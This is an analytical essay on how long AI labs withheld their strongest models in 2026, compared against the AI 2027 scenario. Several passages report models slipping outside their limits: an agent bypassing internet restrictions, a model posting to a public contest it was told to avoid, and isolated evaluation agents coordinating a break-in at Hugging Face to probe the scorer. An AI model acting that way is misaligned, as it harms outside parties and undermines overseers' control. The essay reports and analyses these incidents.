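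OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two smaller, cheaper models trained with similar methods, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* on 22 September. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the large model, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of that report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do. A day later OpenAI launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, advertising "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price.

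GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to have come out since. OpenAI's list of releases has GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and a new image model on 4 November, but no GPT-6.1 Astra up to that date. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI launched two GPT-6.2 models in mid-November. OpenAI also said it generally retires models two generations back, and it will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. With GPT-6.2 on sale, OpenAI has little reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra under its original name, even if it fixes the problem.

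As in AI 2027, OpenAI kept its strongest model and sold a smaller one. But in the scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-2 and Agent-3 as heavily as it can while withholding them from the public. A few days before the shelving, OpenAI had announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The pause probably covered GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, OpenAI got little research out of the model for at least part of the time it withheld it, and the release lag gave it much less of an advantage during that period.

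### Problems with measuring the lag

Measuring a release lag requires a start date, and labs do not define one consistently. OpenAI dates GPT-4 from the end of training, though it kept improving the model for months afterwards. Anthropic dates Mythos Preview from the first wide internal use of an early version. Most of the test results it published in April come from the final snapshot, the last saved copy of the model. Anthropic does not say when it made this snapshot, but it must have been between 24 February and 7 April. The public waited between 63 and 105 days after that snapshot for a comparable model.

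The released model can also differ from the one tested earlier. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI models on visual puzzles, evaluated o3 in December 2024 and again after its release. In April 2025, it reported that OpenAI had confirmed the public o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The 117 days are therefore the wait for a product called o3, and OpenAI may never have released the version tested in December.

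Models that are never released cause a different problem, because they have no release lag to include in an average. The date internal use began is known for too few models to show the effect directly, so it is easier to see with a cruder measure, the time from a model's first public announcement or report to its public release. This is a minimum for the release lag, since staff normally use a model before the public hears of it. On this measure, o1 took 84 days, o3 took 117 and GPT-6 Astra took about 27, counting to the start of its rollout. The average is 76 days.

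That average leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, neither of which had been publicly released by 4 November 2026. By then, 211 days had passed since Mythos Preview was announced and 37 days since GPT-6.1 Astra was reported shelved. Leaving out unreleased models tends to make the average wait too short, because longer waits are more likely to be still unfinished.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, makes use of such unfinished waits. It goes through the waits from shortest to longest and tracks the share of models still unreleased. With five models, the steps are:

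- At 27 days, GPT-6 Astra comes out. Four of the five models are still waiting, or 80%.
- At 37 days, the observation of GPT-6.1 Astra ends with the model still unreleased. The share stays at 80%, but only three models remain under observation.
- At 84 days, o1 comes out. It is one of the three, so the share falls by a third, to 53%.
- At 117 days, o3 comes out. It is one of the remaining two, so the share halves, to 27%.

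The estimated median wait is 117 days. Leaving out the two unfinished waits lowers it to 84 days. The median is also 84 days if Fable 5's launch counts as the public release of Mythos Preview, which would mean that wait ended after 63 days.

| Treatment of the unreleased models | Average wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 76 days | 84 days |
| Count both as unfinished on 4 November 2026 | At least 95 days | 117 days |
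| Count Fable 5 as the release of Mythos Preview; GPT-6.1 Astra as unfinished | At least 66 days | 84 days |

The averages in the lower two rows are minimums because they count an unfinished wait as ending on the last day of observation. Adding the olympiad model as another unfinished wait would leave the median in the second row at 117 days. Five models from two companies are far too few to give a good estimate of a typical lag. The method also assumes that a model still waiting is as likely to be released as any other that has waited as long. That is doubtful for a model that a company has shelved over safety or replaced with a successor, since it may never be released.

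The choice of models also affects the result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came out on the day their makers announced them, so including them would add waits of zero and pull the median down sharply. Labs may also have models they have neither released nor mentioned, which can't be counted even as unfinished waits because nobody outside knows about them. If the most secretive projects also have the longest lags, public records will always make labs look quicker to release models than they are.

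### Have lags grown since 2024?

The known lags do not show growth over time. GPT-4's lag of about seven months, measured from the end of training, is longer than any completed lag in the table. In 2024 and 2025, the full o1 took at least 84 days to reach the public, and o3 took at least 117. In 2026, a model comparable to Mythos Preview reached the public 105 days after internal use began, and the lags for Fable 5 and its two successors were probably under three months each. GPT-6 Astra's lag was at least 27 days, but no public information gives an upper limit.

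These numbers do not show that lags shrank either. Some run from the end of training, some from internal use and some only from an announcement. The earlier ones all come from OpenAI, and most of the later ones come from Anthropic. If a company switched from early announcements to same-day launches, its lag measured from the announcement would shrink even if the real lag stayed the same. Outsiders would need the date of first internal use for every major model to settle the question. Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview but not in its June system card for Mythos 5.

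In 2026, leading labs declined to release their strongest models more often. Anthropic wrote in April that it had never before published a system card for a model without making that model generally available. Within six months, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Government action delayed two other models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In 2024 and early 2025, by contrast, the long public waits were for models that OpenAI had announced before it was ready to sell them. An average of completed lags would miss most of this change.

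The completed lags are similar to the few months OpenBrain takes to release Agent-1 in the scenario. A real lag of 105 days is much shorter than the roughly six months the public waits in 2027 for something close to the January version of Agent-2.

Cybersecurity is the exception. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos-level cyber ability from 24 February, and 258 days later, on 9 November, organisations still had to apply to Anthropic to use it.

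## How far ahead were the unreleased models?

The public waited 105 days for a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. How much people missed in that time depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models they could already buy. In the test results Anthropic published in April 2026, Mythos Preview had a large lead over Anthropic's best public model. Its lead over the best public model from any company was smaller, and on a few tests it was close to zero.

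### Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which went on sale on 5 February, 19 days before staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. It also lists published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both available to customers by early March. The table gives percentage scores for seven of the tests.

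| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix real problems in actively maintained software, often across several files | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) |
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for the six problems of the US high-school mathematics olympiad | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions that defeat most non-experts | 94.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
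| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a computer | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 (GPT-5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 56.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GraphWalks, longest inputs | Trace connections through a network described in a very long text | 80.0 | 38.7 | 21.4 (GPT-5.4) |

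Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 ranges from 3 to 55 points, partly because some tests had little room left for improvement. Opus 4.6 already scored 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, so no model could beat it by more than 8.7 points. Mythos Preview led by 3 points on GPQA Diamond and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, but the two results are much closer when measured by mistakes. It made 37% fewer mistakes than Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 52% fewer on SWE-bench Pro.

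The USAMO has the opposite problem, because each of its six problems is worth about 17 points on this scale, so a model that completes three more proofs gains 50 points. Marking proofs also takes judgement. Anthropic used three AI models as judges, two of them its own, and kept the lowest score any of them gave. The third judge, Google's model, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions, so favouritism by Anthropic's judges probably explains little of the result.

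Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of test. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4 by 7 points on Terminal-Bench, but OpenAI had obtained GPT-5.4's score with specialised software around the model. Anthropic then ran both models on a corrected version of the test with a four-hour time limit, and Mythos Preview scored 92.1% to GPT-5.4's 75.3%, a lead of 17 points.

A model can also score well because it saw the answers during training. Anthropic found some signs of this on three sets of software problems, including SWE-bench Pro, so it filtered out the suspect problems and rescored the models. At the filter's main setting, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorised answers don't explain the lead. But Anthropic ran these checks itself, and outsiders without access to the model could not repeat them.

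These percentages don't measure how much harder the work is that Mythos Preview can do. A commenter in *claude mythos system card preview*, an online discussion, tried to estimate this by converting scores on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 software problems, into the length of task a model completes half the time. Opus 4.6's 80.8% became 6 hours and Mythos Preview's 93.9% became 34.4 hours. The commenter did not trust the method, because nobody knows the highest achievable score. If a perfect programmer could only get 95%, the last few points would represent a much larger gain in ability than if the limit were 100%.

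METR, a research non-profit, directly measures how long a task AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's task length could therefore have been one-third longer than Opus 4.6's, or several times longer.

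Skill at AI research matters most for the scenario, and the evidence on it is thin. Outside testers gave an early Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with Mythos Preview's four insights, implement them and test them. They also noted that the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and that this task was unusually easy to check. The difference between the models is large, though it comes from a single task, and the task is the kind of work OpenBrain gives to Agent-2.

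### What rivals were selling

People who could not buy Mythos Preview could still buy GPT-5.4, which had already scored 95.2% on the USAMO. Mythos Preview's largest gain over Opus 4.6 in the table was on that test, so that gain mostly brought Anthropic level with OpenAI's public model.

Ten of the tests in Anthropic's summary include a score from another company. On those ten, Mythos Preview's median lead is about 15 points over Opus 4.6 and about 9 points over the best public model from any company. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) gives a median lead of 13.1 points on the 17 of 18 tests where Mythos Preview came first. But on seven of those 17, Anthropic listed no other company's score, so the comparison is only with Opus 4.6.

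Opus 4.6 was also not the strongest public model overall. R&D World reported in April that Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave 57 points each to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 to Opus 4.6. Comparing two Anthropic models helps show how fast Anthropic was improving, but it exaggerates the gap between unreleased and public models.

There is a general limit here. Suppose the leading lab reaches some level of ability and would wait *w* months before selling it. Its closest rival reaches the same level *l* months later and sells it after a further *r* months. The public then waits for whichever comes first:

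public's wait = the smaller of *w* and *l* + *r*

If the leader waits longer than *l* + *r*, further delay doesn't change what the public can buy. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. If they sold their models immediately, the public would be at most 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, even if OpenBrain released nothing. A lab needs both a long lead and a policy of withholding to create a wide capability gap.

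This only works if rivals are willing to sell. The reasons for holding back a model often apply to every lab. If the leader withholds a model because it is good at hacking, a responsible rival may do the same when its own model becomes as capable, and *r* grows along with *w*. A government could also impose the same delay on every lab.

### The simulated network attack

Hacking is a good test of whether rivals limit the gap, since Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos Preview was the model's hacking ability. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the institute reported the same result for GPT-5.5.

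Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists GPT-5.5 as available to customers from 23 April. That was 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and 47 days before Fable 5 went on sale. If GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, a rival had closed the gap in about two months. Fable 5 did not close it, because it routes cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in June that the restricted Mythos 5 scored "far ahead" of Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing working attacks.

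The matching scores are only weak evidence that the two models are equally reliable. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so one model could be several times more reliable than the other.

The institute may also have tested a different version of GPT-5.5 from the one sold to the public. Evaluators often get a model before its launch, or with some of its safeguards switched off. Epoch AI labels its entries for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting "pre-release", so the model it tested may have differed slightly from the one customers received. If the institute used a version without the usual safeguards, its result shows that a model on public sale had the ability, but not that an ordinary customer could get the model to use it.

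### From months to points

A more general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The expected score of a model with ability *c* on a test of difficulty *d* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

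where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. An improvement that lifts a model from 50% to 73% on one test would lift it only from 95% to 98% on an easier one, which is another reason why the differences between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 vary so much.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently been rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, it rises about 4 points in 105 days and a little over 2 in the 58 days until GPT-5.5's release. GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 4.5 points higher, 158.2, in April 2026, so a customer who was 4 points behind was using something like the previous winter's best model. OpenBrain's six-month lead over the public in July 2027 would equal 7.5 points at the same pace, but research in the story moves much faster.

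Four points is also less than the uncertainty about a single model. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8.

The conversion assumes that the unreleased model is on the usual trend, which Mythos Preview probably was not. Anthropic built its own version of the index, with many private tests, and found that its models' scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Mythos Preview as before. The result depends heavily on the start date chosen for the faster period, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Even so, 4 points is more likely too low than too high for this model.

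The lead among public models changed four times in about seven months, going by the central scores and release dates in Epoch AI's list. OpenAI had the best public model in August 2025 with GPT-5. Google took the lead in November with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back in December with GPT-5.2. Google led again from 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. Some of the margins were tiny. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, which is far too little to say which was better. OpenAI and Google were roughly level, with Anthropic's public models close behind, so none of the three could expect to hold back a model for long before another sold something similar.

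Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind but harder to withdraw. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. At 15 points a year, four months would equal 5 points rather than 8, so converting months into points is only approximate. Scores rise in jumps, so the size of a gap depends a good deal on whether a new model has just come out.

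If American labs stopped releasing new models, open-weight developers could still give the public steadily better ones. Open-weight models might improve more slowly, though, because their developers could no longer train them on the outputs of the newest closed models.

### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which it described as more capable than Mythos 5. The disclosure appeared in a 186-page Risk Report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release the model. Of all the cases up to that month, this looks most like OpenBrain's policy in early 2027, because Anthropic had a better model than any it offered to customers or partners and intended to keep it internal.

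The lead seems to have been moderate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that on CoBench, one of Anthropic's in-house tests, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Fable 5, which the public could use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it was about 12 points behind Model 2 on this test for requests that did not trigger its filters.

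CoBench may not be a good guide to general ability. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower on it than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had told its partners to expect the newer model to be comparable or somewhat stronger. If a model can score that much lower without being less capable overall, part of Model 2's lead may not reflect greater general ability. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for its own internal tasks. That would make it less impressive as a general model, but more relevant to AI 2027, where OpenBrain specialises its models in AI research and neglects other skills.

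All these scores come from Anthropic, which also designed the test. Nobody outside the company can use CoBench to compare Model 2 with the models OpenAI and Google were selling in August, so Model 2's lead over the best public model from any company is unknown.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping Model 2 internal also differ from OpenBrain's. Axios described Model 2 as exploratory. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had passed Anthropic's checks so far but had not gone through all the usual pre-release testing. The two accounts are consistent, since a company has little reason to finish safety tests for a product it doesn't intend to sell.

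The gap may not have lasted long. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it called its most capable model, 18 days after the disclosure. If that comparison included internal models, the public then had something at least as good as Model 2. On hacking, Anthropic claimed only that the 5.1 models were the strongest "of any model we have released", so it may have had a stronger one internally.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

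The most striking results from unreleased models are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October, it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in the October release.

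Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone can run those checks, so outsiders don't need to trust OpenAI about these results. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts overstates how many results outsiders can be confident in, at least until mathematicians have read the rest.

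A correct proof also doesn't show how far the model was ahead of public ones. On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked on the problem in a personal capacity, posted closely related results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. So others could have reached the September result without OpenAI's model.

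Higher spending, rather than better models, might explain a good part of the apparent gap. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* relays reports that OpenAI spent $15 million on the September result and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. At $50 per million tokens, the public price for Claude Fable 5.1 output, $15 million would buy 300 billion tokens. Hardly any customer spends that much on one question. We would have to give a public model the same budget to find out how much of the gap spending explains.

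Specialisation is also plausible. Mathematics suits AI training because a computer can check a formal proof and reward the model for getting it right. Labs have built unreleased systems for mathematics before. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased, and gives it no score for general ability. OpenAI had success with hundreds of problems in one release, so it probably did not rely on a trick that only worked for one theorem, but the problems were all in mathematics.

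### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A written version of the proof would have run to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the 17 million lines of Lean code.

Outsiders checked the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the library's existing definition of the hypothesis, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the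 checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute will wait at least two years after publication before it considers awarding its $1 million prize.

These checks show that the theorem is true, but not which model helped to prove it, how much of the work the model did, or what it cost. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude, as International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The claim that it was an unreleased research version comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, as summarised by Business Today. Her report relies on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, which is decent evidence, but outsiders cannot check it as they checked the proof.

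The model also had expert help from Alpöge, who worked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards an approach based on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that he found a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers, and that Claude worked out a crucial detail of how to apply the substitute. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts it worked out. Claude may have done things no mathematician could have done in six weeks and still have needed a mathematician to guide it to the right approach.

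The proof's length alone doesn't imply a huge budget. At 10 to 20 tokens per line, 17 million lines come to between 170 and 340 million tokens, which would cost $8,500 to $17,000 at Fable 5.1's price. The true cost must have been much higher, since this estimate covers only writing out the final text once, without any failed attempts. If the search cost a few hundred thousand dollars, the model was probably far better at mathematics than anything on sale, but if it cost tens of millions, a public model with the same budget might have found the proof too.

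A human may have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. If the proof holds up, the problem was within reach of human methods in 2026, and an AI proof would be weaker evidence of an ability beyond the best people, though Claude's six weeks would still be fast.

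It is also unclear whether the same model would be as far ahead at other work. Understanding AI says the skill may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, but notes that the proof resembles the kind of mathematical optimisation that improves AI models. AI research would benefit from that skill, but it also depends on research taste, which a proof checker can't assess.

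The most informative comparison would be with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released 11 days before the announcement. If it were given another unsolved problem of similar difficulty, with the same mathematician and budget, the result would show how much of the achievement was due to the unreleased model.

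## How much did outsiders learn about unreleased models?

AI 2027 treats withholding a model and keeping it secret as nearly the same thing. OpenBrain neither sells Agent-4 nor admits that it exists, and the public hears of it only because an employee leaks a memo. In 2026, developers often withheld a model without keeping it secret. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, but it published a 244-page system card for the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

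Outsiders heard about unreleased models in several ways, with delays of a few days to a few months.

| What outsiders learned | Start, inside the lab | Public | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview existed | In use from 24 February | By 27 March | At most 31 days | Leaked drafts |
| Mythos Preview's test results | In use from 24 February | 7 April | 42 days | System card |
| An OpenAI model had misbehaved in internal use | Date not public | 20 July | At least several weeks | OpenAI's post |
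| Hackers had attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | The victim |
| How OpenAI's agents carried out that attack | 11 July | 26 August | 46 days | OpenAI and two outside groups |
| Anthropic's Model 2 existed | Training ended in July | 14 August | 14 to 44 days | Risk report |
| Anthropic's Model 4 existed | Training ended in September or October | 5 November | 5 to 65 days | METR's report |

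### What the labs chose to publish

The Mythos Preview card gave outsiders much more than test scores. In it, Anthropic described reckless actions by early internal versions and gave examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff had come to use the model broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. In AI 2027, the public gets no comparable information about Agent-2.

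The card was weakest on AI research. Anthropic concluded that the advances behind Mythos Preview came from human researchers and not from AI help. It considered its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but the details were sensitive, so readers had to take the company's word for it. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, another forum post, quotes the card's description of this evidence as what Anthropic was "least able to substantiate publicly".

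OpenAI publicized a model's success before it disclosed the model's misbehavior. In May 2026 it announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. About two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that during limited internal use the model, which can work on one task for a very long time, had got around restrictions that earlier models worked within. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitoring system, and restored access for some staff several weeks before publishing the post. It did not say when the pause began, how many people had used the model or how often it had misbehaved.

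Some of the withheld model's research had already become public without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the model also entered a public online contest with a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

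The third kind of voluntary publication is the periodic risk report. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. The August report disclosed Model 2, which staff were already using heavily, and Model 1, which was broadly similar to the Mythos models. Anthropic did not expect to use Model 1 widely, even internally.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. If Anthropic kept publishing every six months with the same lag, a model that staff began using on 16 July might not appear in a report until February, seven months later. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to just before Agent-4 in about that time. Other publications can provide information between reports, as they did in the autumn, but periodic reports alone would be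 too slow to keep up with research in the scenario.

### The leak and the Hugging Face attack

The March leak revealed Mythos Preview about 11 days before Anthropic announced it. The Decoder describes two versions of a draft post, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. The drafts described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model with selected customers and considered it a "step change".

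This leak was much less revealing than the one in AI 2027. The documents were drafts of an announcement that Anthropic meant to publish, so the leak mostly made the news public earlier. The drafts also contained no detailed test results, which outsiders got only from the system card.

OpenAI itself did not at first understand the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It published its post on the long-running model the same day. The post doesn't mention Hugging Face, but OpenAI may have finished writing it before learning of its agents' likely role.

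In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as one of two reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, each published a report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Mills later reported that unreleased models were responsible.

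Bringing in outsiders also changed the explanation for the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had said that two of its models did it to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers. OpenAI's count of models needn't conflict with METR's count of agents, since one model can run as hundreds of agents.

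Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that after the events at OpenAI, Anthropic went back through its own evaluations and found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, including three in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic hadn't noticed these cases earlier, so even a completely candid risk report written in June would have left them out. In AI 2027, the silo knows roughly what its models are doing until Agent-4 and only outsiders are uninformed, whereas in July 2026 insiders were also learning some of this information for the first time.

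### An invited investigator

METR learned more about Anthropic's unreleased models than any other outside group whose findings are public. It spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside the company and published a report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's approximate dates for the end of training were July for Model 2, August or September for Model 3, and September or October for Model 4. METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

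These dates answer a question that Anthropic's launch announcements left open. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, went on sale between 40 and 100 days after Model 3 finished training. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

The public saw only part of what METR saw. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, and left it free to reach its own conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as writing, "we redacted a lot". He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

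That is a reasonable trade-off, but it requires outsiders to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic also invited METR while preparing to go public, when it had good reason to look open. However, the findings were not especially flattering, since METR expected AI to play a larger role in Anthropic's research soon. This makes it less likely that Anthropic steered the result.

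### The Axios report

On 24 November, Mills reported that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the companies' newest models. Her sources said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones on sale, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

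Mills's report is the closest thing in the record to OpenBrain's decision in the spring of 2027 to keep Agent-3 in-house, but Mills described a debate that had not yet been settled. One option under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics, which is less restrictive than OpenBrain's decision.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company confirmed or disputed that its internal models are much stronger than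 its public ones.

Mills had two dozen sources, so it is very unlikely that she was misled about the mood inside the companies. Their accounts are weaker evidence of the size of the gap. She published no measurements, and "far more powerful" could mean anything from a large lead in mathematics to a large lead in everything. The people most alarmed by a model may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter.

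Some of the other evidence points to a smaller gap at Anthropic. Mowshowitz seems to think Model 4 and Mythos 5.2 are reasonably close in capability. If he is right, Mills's sources were either exaggerating or thinking of another model, perhaps the research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof. Outsiders don't know whether that version is Model 4.

OpenAI had published some relevant measurements two days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

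log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, with lower scores being better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to solve long-standing mathematics problems consistently at about 0.76. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so the 0.76 figure probably describes at least one model the public cannot use.

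OpenAI's figures are hard to turn into a capability gap. If they use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at the last milestone. That ten-point rise covers all the progress from the first ChatGPT to new results in mathematics. The measure also leaves out gains from later training, and other labs have not published comparable figures. Still, OpenAI disclosed more than most labs do. Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

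### One whistleblower or many sources

Mythos Preview's existence stayed secret for about a month, as Agent-4's does in the scenario, and its test results stayed secret for longer. The labs of 2026 were therefore not much quicker than OpenBrain to tell the public about a new model. But a month of secrecy mattered less because AI research was moving far more slowly than in the scenario's September 2027.

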